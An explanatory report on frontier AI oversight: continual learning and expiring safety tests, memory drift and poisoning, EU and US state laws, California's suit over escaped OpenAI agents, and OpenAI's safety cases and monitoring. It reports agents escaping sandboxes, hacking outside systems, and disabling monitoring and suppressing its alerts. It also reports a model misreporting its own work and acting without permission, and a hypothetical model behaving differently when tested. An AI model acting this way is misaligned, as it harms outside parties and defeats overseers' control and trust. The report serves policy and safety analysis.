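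A quick check that compares each new checkpoint with the previous one could miss this decline every time. With 1,000 test requests, chance alone moves the measured refusal rate by about 0.7 points, far more than the 0.1-point drop between checkpoints. After two weeks, comparing the latest checkpoint with the version that the evaluators tested would reveal the decline, because the gap of 6.7 points is far larger than the noise. Jackson and colleagues compare new checkpoints with the previous version but don't say whether Cursor also compares them with an older one.

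### Weights that change during use

Even Cursor's weights stay fixed for the few hours that customers use each checkpoint. Continual learning in the full sense means that a model keeps learning from new experience without losing what it knew. Several research groups are trying to do this inside the model.

One approach puts the changes in a separate part of the network. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module updates its weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. HOPE, a later Google model, has layers that learn at different speeds, so the fast ones can absorb new information while the slow ones preserve the old. The newsletter Transformer reports that HOPE has at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the newsletter that such systems were probably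 just making the model "forget a little bit less".

In October 2026 the same Google group described a method in which a model alternates between use and "sleep". According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in short-term memory while it works. During sleep it stops taking input, moves the information into previously unused weights and rehearses on examples it generates itself. When the model learned a series of unfamiliar languages this way, its performance on the earlier ones barely dropped. The method is published research, and Google has not said that any product uses it.

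The following month, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reported a more literal case of a model changing itself. Researchers gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights and a set of practice problems in mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody has independently replicated the result.

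### Has a frontier developer done it?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google continuously updates the weights of its main models from live use. In January 2026, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" that year, but by late November no large developer had announced a product that did so.

The claim that came closest to continued learning after release was about Grok. In February 2026, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements based on use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. Even if he kept the promise, the improvements could come from ordinary retraining or changes to the system prompt.

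Cursor is the clearest case of frequent updates, and whether it counts as a frontier developer is increasingly debatable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 is close to GPT-5.5 in coding ability and that the company is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, obtained the right to buy Cursor in April 2026 and had bought it by August. Cursor, which has the most public experience of online learning, therefore belongs to a group that also develops frontier models.

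Outsiders would find it hard to detect a change of practice elsewhere, because a model alias can point to new weights without changing its name.

The methods give developers a reason to be slow. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a model, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers introduced new tasks or updated facts in stages and checked after each stage what the model had learned and lost.

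- Rewriting the prompt worked fastest but lasted least. One such method raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40 per cent and lost nearly all of that after the next stage, which was biology.
- Training a model partly to imitate its own earlier version preserved skills well. But when researchers used this method to teach it facts that had changed on Wikipedia, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect.
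- Reinforcement learning handled changed facts best among the methods that alter weights, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise.

The last result matters for learning from customers, because their reactions are noisy too. Cursor has the large batches of data it needs to make progress, but a developer updating a model for one customer would have far less. Most of the study's tests used a single small model, so larger models may behave differently. The study did not measure safety.

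### When test results expire

Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) describes the consequences for safety testing. A government institute that tests a frozen model can expect its report to stay accurate until the next version. If the model learns from users, the report is out of date after the first update, and the institute can't tell how much the model has changed since it was tested.

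His example, which doesn't require an attacker, is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from everyone who uses it. Legitimate discussions with security researchers make it better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have honest purposes, so the assistant learns that an objection is usually a good reason to comply, which also helps the few who lie. It might also learn to recognise the formal, probing style of a safety test and be more careful during tests than elsewhere.

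Continual testing is not enough, because a model that learns from its interactions may also learn from the tests and become good at passing them. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy of each version with learning switched off, if they can get one.

Barez suggests limiting drift and re-evaluating a model when it exceeds the limits, logging what the model learned, keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from those that learn, and certifying models continuously rather than once. He says that none of these ideas is fully developed. Drift limits are the easiest to connect to existing tests. If evaluators accept a change of at most D in some measured behaviour, and each update moves it by up to v, a result stays valid for D / v updates. For Lathe, a tolerance of 2 points and a drift of 0.1 points per update give 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace, so the result of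 the two-week evaluation would expire before the evaluation was finished.

It is hard to choose a measure for limiting how much a model may change. Weights are easy to compare, but the size of a change to them is a poor guide to its effect. The Rio Times describes another experiment, from November 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent of weights would have allowed that edit. Behaviour is a better measure, but a limit on changes in refusals would miss a new skill that nobody had thought to test. Barez hopes that researchers will eventually be able to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal have survived an update, though current methods for finding such mechanisms assume that the model does not change.

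The position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) proposes testing how a system changes over time as well as its state at release. Evaluators would run many copies through long simulated deployments with different users, including hostile ones. At intervals they would switch off learning and measure each copy's abilities and behaviour. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can drift into and help train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change.

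Simulating how a model will change after release may not work, for two reasons that Pacchiardi and colleagues take from dynamical systems theory. Two copies that start almost identical might diverge so fast that forecasts become useless after a short time, as with the weather. Or the model might have several stable patterns of behaviour, so that every simulation settles into a harmless one while some rare sequence of inputs leads to another. Evaluators can demonstrate either problem with a single example, but they can't rule it out with any number of clean simulations.

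They therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. A developer could use update rules under which small differences shrink over time, stop a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or pause and reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. Cursor's cycle already has a simple version of this in step 4, where a bad result stops the rollout. These measures would be voluntary, and a company whose product improves every five hours has a commercial reason not to pause.

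### Memory with frozen weights

All this may matter less if developers never need to change weights during use, because stored notes can hold much of what a model learns. Suppose Lathe has room for 300,000 tokens of notes, does 12 tasks a day and adds 500 tokens after each one. The space would fill up in 50 days, and by then its maker may have a new model that can take over the notes and condense them. Using notes also saves the maker the expense of running a separate set of weights for each customer.

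The July comparison offers some support for this. A file of advice that an agent compiled from its earlier attempts raised its success rate on three-step tasks in a simulated Gmail from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent, with no change to the weights. But elsewhere in the study, agents using prompt-based methods quickly forgot what they had learned, and notes are likely to work better for facts about a customer than for new skills.

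Stored memory is also easier to correct than weights, so Barez excludes it from continual learning. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues include stored memory because a system that consults its notes answers the same question differently after a month of use. For testing, they have the better argument, because evaluations measure behaviour, whichever part of the system changed it.

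*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with seven models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents first did harmless tasks and saved what they had learned. The researchers then measured how often the agents complied with harmful requests on three benchmarks. Compliance rose for every model on every benchmark. On BrowserART, which tests agents that use a web browser, it went from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

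Longer prompts did not cause the effect. When the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o complied with 38 per cent of requests and Claude with 17 per cent, almost the same as at the start. They favour the explanation that experience from harmless tasks contains a lot about how to get things done and nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more of these harmless entries made the agents less safe. Saving examples of refusals helped, but also made the agents refuse some reasonable requests.

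Memory can therefore make a test result out of date. In this experiment, in the runs where agents kept adding to their memory, most of the damage came early and did not reverse. Testing an agent with a memory full of typical work, as well as with an empty one, would partly address this, but it wouldn't cover tampering. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, a single malicious item that an agent had read and stored could influence its behaviour in later sessions, although some memory systems resisted this much better than others.

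A change to the weights reaches every customer at once, while a corrupted memory usually affects only one. But Cursor has one new checkpoint to test every five hours, whereas a developer with a million customers has a million different memories, none of which it examined before release. If the developer tested 300 randomly chosen memories and none caused serious misbehaviour, then by the rule of thumb used earlier it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the rest would. That could still affect up to 10,000 customers.

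## Where laws draw the line between development and deployment

Most duties in frontier AI laws apply when a model reaches the market or an outside user. The laws vary in what they require before then, and courts have barely begun to interpret the key terms. There is also no obvious moment for a legal check when a model changes every five hours or when staff come to rely on it gradually.

Two of the four laws compared here were in force in December 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act starts on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day, but its main duties begin only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety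 Law*, 2026).

### The EU's two triggers

The AI Act regulates AI systems and, separately, the general-purpose models inside them. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available commercially in the EU, even if free of charge. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for its intended purpose, either to whoever will first operate it or "for own use in the Union".

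The Act can therefore apply to a company that has no customers. Lathe's maker has probably put a system into service if it gives its Dublin staff a coding agent built on Lathe, but probably not if only its San Francisco staff use the agent.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients fits this definition well, but an agent escaping from a sandbox does not, because nobody intended the escape. A training run with deliberate live access is harder to classify because the agent uses real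 websites as intended, but the developer's aim is to change the weights.

A narrower exemption, Article 2(6), covers systems and models that exist for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model built for safety research. In their view, a model used to speed up work on its commercial successor would not qualify.

Recital 97 deals with a developer's internal use of its own model. (Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but impose no duties themselves.) It contains three statements that pull in different directions:

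- If a developer builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are inessential to any product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

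Kwon and Casper rely on the first statement to argue that most internal use of a general-purpose model triggers the Act, since a model needs tools and connections before it can do much work. A developer could cite the second statement to argue against this. The third supports Kwon and Casper's argument for frontier models, although a developer could still dispute which duties are "relevant".

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes the provider's later work on the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show compliance, likewise commits signatories to managing systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle".

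Kwon and Casper point out, however, that signatories owe a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. If the model stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety processes. The Act also defines a provider partly by whether it has entered the market, so a developer that never releases a model or puts a system into service may avoid the duties altogether.

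### Three American states

California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, because its "frontier developers" include anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute defines "deploy" as to "make a frontier model available to a third party", but excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws).

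A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer also has duties that apply before deployment. It must publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, risks from internal use, and how it reviews safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

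SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which can extend the law into training. For example, OpenAI promises in its framework to have safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, so breaking that promise could violate California law. A company that promises less in its framework has fewer obligations under this requirement. Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute over compliance with a framework, though it concerned a release rather than training. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

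Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm, removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York copied much of this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of "deploy" as California's law. But in New York the state office must agree to any alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer only has to announce one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York,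 so a company may have to register before it has released anything.

Illinois uses the same two triggers, deployment and extensive internal use, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits by independent third parties.

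### Four cases under four laws

Suppose Lathe's maker exceeds every threshold, has signed the EU Code and has staff in the EU and all three states. Four things happen:

1. During an RL run, Lathe gets out of its sandbox and copies non-public files from a government website. Nobody is hurt.
2. An outside evaluator tests Lathe before release, and Lathe breaks into a small company.
3. Staff use Lathe for real work for six weeks before its release.
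4. After release, the maker updates Lathe's weights every five hours.

The table applies each law as if all its provisions were already in force.

| Case | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training accident** | **Unsettled:** the Act excludes development before market entry, but the Code's incident reporting covers the whole lifecycle | Probably no report, because the harm is too small | Probably no report, for the same reason | Probably no report, for the same reason |
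| **Evaluator's accident** | **Unsettled:** depends partly on whether this is testing "in real world conditions" | Not deployment; probably no report | Not deployment; probably no report | Probably no report |
| **Six weeks of internal use** | Probably covered for systems used in the EU; **unsettled** for the model itself | Framework and confidential summaries apply; **unsettled:** what "extensively" means | As in California, but the state must approve any other reporting schedule | Similar duties, plus annual audits; **unsettled:** what "extensively" means |
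| **Updates every five hours** | One continuing model; **unsettled:** when small changes together require a new report | New transparency report only for a "substantially modified" version; **unsettled:** when small changes add up to one | As in California | Similar rule |

The accidents in the first two cases probably don't have to be reported in the three states because of how those laws define a "critical safety incident". California and New York list four kinds. Two involve death or bodily injury, one from loss of control of a model and the other from theft of or tampering with its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this shows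 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The theft of a government file meets none of these. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not meet the first three. The fourth might apply if agents had hidden what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, so that exclusion shouldn't cover deceiving the people running the test.

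Even when an incident qualifies, the deadline depends on when the developer notices it. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare portal access in its logs, and those weeks would not have counted against either deadline.

In the evaluator's case, the reporting duty still falls on the developer, which may hear about the accident only if the evaluator tells it. California lets members of the public file reports, so the evaluator could file one but doesn't have to. The phrase "primary purpose" is also hard to apply when a trusted partner receives Lathe early to fix bugs in its own software and sends comments back, because the partner is both using and evaluating the model. Whether the maker has deployed Lathe, and so owes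 a transparency report, depends on which purpose is primary.

A developer could use a model internally for six weeks without a quarterly summary falling due. If summaries are due every 91 days and the use begins on a random day, there is about a 46 per cent chance (42/91) that one falls due during those six weeks. Even then, the summary covers only assessments the developer has made. Developers must also describe how they review safeguards before extensive internal use. This requirement is better timed, but neither California nor New York specifies how many users, tasks or weeks make use "extensive".

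Internal agents may also come closest to the deception category. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Whether OpenAI had to report this would depend on what the agents actually did and whether OpenAI judged that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

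Updating Lathe every five hours produces 1,752 versions a year. Under the state laws, the developer writes the criteria for when a change is substantial, and under the EU Code, it judges when a change undermines its earlier safety argument enough to require an updated report. Small changes can add up unnoticed, as in the earlier example of Lathe's refusal rate, so regulators could require developers to compare each version with the last one they reported on. Regulators would not need to decide how large a single update may be.

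### The gaps between the rules

Kwon and Casper group such problems into three gaps, including unclear scope, as with the word "extensively", and checking compliance at fixed points when systems change continuously. They describe a model that passes an assessment in January, then is retrained and connected to new tools in February. By March it may be much more capable, yet no single change has required a disclosure.

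The third gap is that regulators may not know an internal model exists, and a power to demand documents is of little use if they don't know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but it would prohibit only non-compliant deployment outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without the government learning of it.

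New York's registration rule helps identify the companies but doesn't list their internal models. Kwon and Casper wrote before Illinois passed its law. Audits under that law could help regulators, who otherwise see only company summaries. How much they help will depend on whether auditors can examine logs and internal models as well as documents.

Whistleblowers are another source of information, but California's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. An engineer who maintains the training cluster may not be covered, even if they are the first to see strange network traffic. Law firms disagree on when Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine gives 2027, while the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026)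 gives 2028.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code settles what a developer should disclose about internal models, so Charnock and colleagues propose contents for the reports. Developers would disclose how long models work unsupervised, who can use them, how each internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on a few benchmarks of AI research ability, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They would also describe how they had tried to defeat their own safeguards. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, so outside checks of this kind can be useful.

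The paper suggests reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This would cover a new model's first six weeks, which a quarterly schedule can miss. Charnock and colleagues accept that such reports carry risks. For example, news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Here too, they would give the details only to regulators or trusted third parties.

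Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a single risk report format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU Code. Whenever a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the deployment was safe. To limit the work, the report could cover only the most capable or highest-risk internal model. The developer would tell regulators confidentially about any signs of insider threats. Tying the report to the start of internal use is the most useful part of the proposal, because readers could object while the model was still inside the company.

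None of these proposals deals fully with models that learn from their users. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Lawfare, 2025), law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that such models would undermine rules based on training compute, since a model could gain abilities after that compute was counted. SB 53 counts retraining that "the developer applies", which would presumably include updates like Cursor's but might not include learning on a customer's own machines.

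Models that keep learning while in use would also complicate liability. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent's ordinary use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but probably understands the model least of the three. Today the company that knows most about a frontier model usually also controls it, which makes it a natural target for regulation. Rules aimed at companies' practices could miss important changes that happen after a model leaves the company.

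Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, checks on individual users' copies, or limits on how developers allow models to learn. Monitoring every copy could also mean monitoring its user, so limits on learning may be easier to start with. He presents all this as speculative.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit by a state over the agents' attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Neither of the suit's claims depends on whether OpenAI had deployed a model.

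The first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models and let agents into other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance, which requires conduct affecting a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

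Some of the underlying facts come from OpenAI's own reports, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the training run of 20 September that continued after a monitor had flagged it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further. It alleges that OpenAI:

- knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway;
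- ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped;
- broke its own internal policies;
- obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of the incidents.

No court had ruled on any of this when the suit was reported. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for disclosing incidents.

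The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. These were not 80 successful attacks, and the public can't yet tell how serious most of them were. But if the figures are right, outsiders knew of only about a third of the incidents.

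California wants a court order changing how OpenAI develops and tests models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted misled users instead. The order probably matters more than the penalties, because a judge could impose conditions on training and testing that no AI statute contains.

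The case may show whether a developer is liable under general law for harm from a model it never released. The key questions seem to be whether such harm was foreseeable, as the state alleges, given what OpenAI knew about its models, and whether a series of separate break-ins, most with limited damage, affects enough people to be a public nuisance. If the state wins on the first claim alone, other companies may mainly learn to promise less about their safeguards.

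A settlement could leave both questions unanswered, and a trial court's decision would not bind other courts. A ruling for the state would still make the line between development and deployment less important, because a company could be liable on either side of it.

### Should research be exempt?

The main argument for exempting research is that most of it affects nobody outside the laboratory. Developers change models constantly, and having to report each experiment in advance would slow useful work, including safety work. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a narrow exemption could discourage beneficial experiments. Regulators would also need access to trade secrets, which would create more copies that could be stolen. New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, which lack the large developers' legal departments and seldom train frontier-size models.

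A law on research would also be harder to enforce than one on release, because it has to define what counts as an experiment.

These are good reasons to exempt an offline experiment. They are weaker for a training run with live access or an agent with passwords to important systems, because they depend on the work affecting nobody outside the lab. Clinical trials have their own rules before a product is approved, and American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. The EU similarly excludes testing in real-world conditions from its research exemption, though its definition of such testing fits a planned trial better than an escaped agent.

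Kwon and Casper suggest basing a company's duties on how it uses a system, for example whether it relies on the system's work, lets it access sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. The duties would then cover a model that helps build its successor, even if the developer called the work research. But regulators would have trouble checking these facts. A rule that applied once a company had used a set total amount of computing power to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could burden a harmless project and miss a dangerous short one.

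A research exemption could instead depend on containment. It would cover work in sealed environments and end when a model gained live access or permission to change systems that people rely on. Accidents would still be hard to classify, because a developer may wrongly believe that an environment is sealed. The exemption should therefore end when containment fails, and the developer should have to report the failure even if nobody was hurt. Under current state laws, an escape that does little damage can remain confidential, although it may be the best warning a regulator could get.

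## How developers now separate research, internal use and release

Laws largely leave developers to decide which checks a model must pass before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* put the main check just before deployment for all but the most dangerous class of model. By November 2026, OpenAI had moved to reviewing a model each time it gains wider access, including when it moves from the research cluster to the company's own employees.

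### OpenAI's three stages

In its 18 November post on managing frontier AI risk, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards together at each stage, and the model advances only after a safety review. ITHome's summary of the post lists what employees can connect a model to during internal deployment.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
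|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it | Sandboxes without live internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees doing practical work | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside | Whatever customers connect | Alignment and system-level controls |

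Suppose Lathe 2 has finished RL and engineers want it to repair the company's billing software. Roughly the same people would use it as before, but its affordances would increase sharply because it would leave the sandbox and get passwords to a live system. A check at release would not cover this step. OpenAI holds its first review at this point and its second when access widens to outsiders.

The last column shows why a review belongs between stages. An internal agent is useful only if developers loosen the tight limits of the research stage, and safety then depends more on the agent's good conduct. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether the evidence of good conduct has grown as much as the agent's access. Most of that evidence comes from tests, which a capable model may recognise as tests.

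It is less clear who is responsible for the decision. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee them. The word "may" leaves open which decisions reach either body. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

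GPT-6.1 Astra is the one public example of a model stopped at the last review before release. OpenAI scrapped its planned release in September after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more often pushed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL, so a model that fails a review can go back to an earlier stage.

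The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that behaves badly, but weaker evidence that the gate would withstand commercial pressure, because Sam Altman said the model would not have been good for users anyway. A harder test would be a model that customers were eager to use and that worried only the safety staff.

### What a safety case adds

OpenAI wants the review to examine a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the test results justify going ahead.

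A safety case for Lathe 2's RL run might start with the claim that the run will not seriously harm anyone outside the company. Three further claims could support it:

- the training tasks don't reward harmful shortcuts, on the evidence of a review of the tasks and graders;
- the sandbox holds, on the evidence of repeated attempts by the company's own testers to get out;
- staff would notice and stop an escape in time, on the evidence of drills.

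Confidence in the whole case should depend on how the claims fit together. If the conclusion needs all three claims to be true, and reviewers are 90 per cent sure of each, they should be only about 73 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.9³). If any one of the claims would be enough to prevent harm, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000 (0.1³). Both figures assume that the claims fail independently. Writing the argument down lets a critic see which structure the team is relying on.

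### The September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in most detail:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
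2. Someone else writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
4. If nobody answers a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly found security hole, staff start a plan to pause every affected run.
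5. After a serious incident, researchers investigate the cause, OpenAI notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible, and it publishes the findings when the investigation ends.

For the first step, the team needs evidence on how training data and graders were checked, how well containment held up under attack, and whether monitors catch the known kinds of misbehaviour. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds at which this stops the model from advancing. They should also keep agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter, which would have helped when OpenAI had to reconstruct events weeks later.

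Giving each reviewer a veto makes it more likely that a fatal flaw will stop the run. If three reviewers each independently have a 50 per cent chance of spotting the flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³), but a majority will spot it only half the time. The actual gain is smaller, because three executives of one company reading the same file will tend to miss the same things. The written dissent should help by showing all three the opposing argument. Its value depends on who writes it, since a colleague of the case's author who also wants the run to go ahead may not look very hard for flaws.

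OpenAI also wants to use performance reviews to hold the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for the safety case. This gives the leader a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also discourage them from admitting that the case was wrong.

The automatic pause, as Bu describes it, happens only if an alert goes unanswered. It would probably not have stopped the September training run, which continued for hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A better default would be to pause the run on any priority alert until someone with authority decides to restart it.

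The guidelines cover only RL training, and when they appeared they were recommendations that OpenAI was still putting into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each job also needs authorisation from a central system before a model produces any output for it, and if that system fails, all the jobs stop. This makes the safety case harder to skip, but its quality still depends on the reviewers.

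### How far a safety case can be trusted

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. An aircraft maker can argue that a fixed design is safe when its possible failures are well understood. An RL run changes the model at every step, and the people writing the case are partly guessing what it will learn to do.

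Feakins and colleagues argue for rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. They define a safety case in terms of a system and the context in which it is to be deployed, which suggests one difficulty with using the method for training. During a training run the system keeps changing, and its context changes whenever an engineer adds a tool. The case would need limits on both, and a new review whenever the run exceeded them.

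The September run had a simpler weakness. Its safety case relied on a false assumption about the network. Someone had written the assumption down, so the mistake was easy to identify afterwards. But before the run, the written argument may have made the company too confident in its network controls.

Mowshowitz doubts that the guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would put companies "miles ahead" of present practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. That seems a fair judgement, since the procedure's main benefit is that it forces people to state and defend their assumptions.

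### What monitoring covers and costs

Until August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal deployments, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all training and other model use that involved tools. The break-in at Hugging Face came from evaluations, which were not among those priorities.

OpenAI's 18 August post described wider monitoring, which became compulsory for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it became compulsory whenever the model used tools, for any purpose, once OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking ability. Business Today reported that by late October the monitoring also covered staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In November, OpenAI reported that it covered most internal and external deployment settings, including every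 internal deployment that uses tools.

The August threshold leaves out weaker models like ROME, though a developer with limited resources would sensibly begin with the strongest ones.

OpenAI also set deadlines for its staff. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The September run came a month later, so this expectation did not guarantee a prompt stop.

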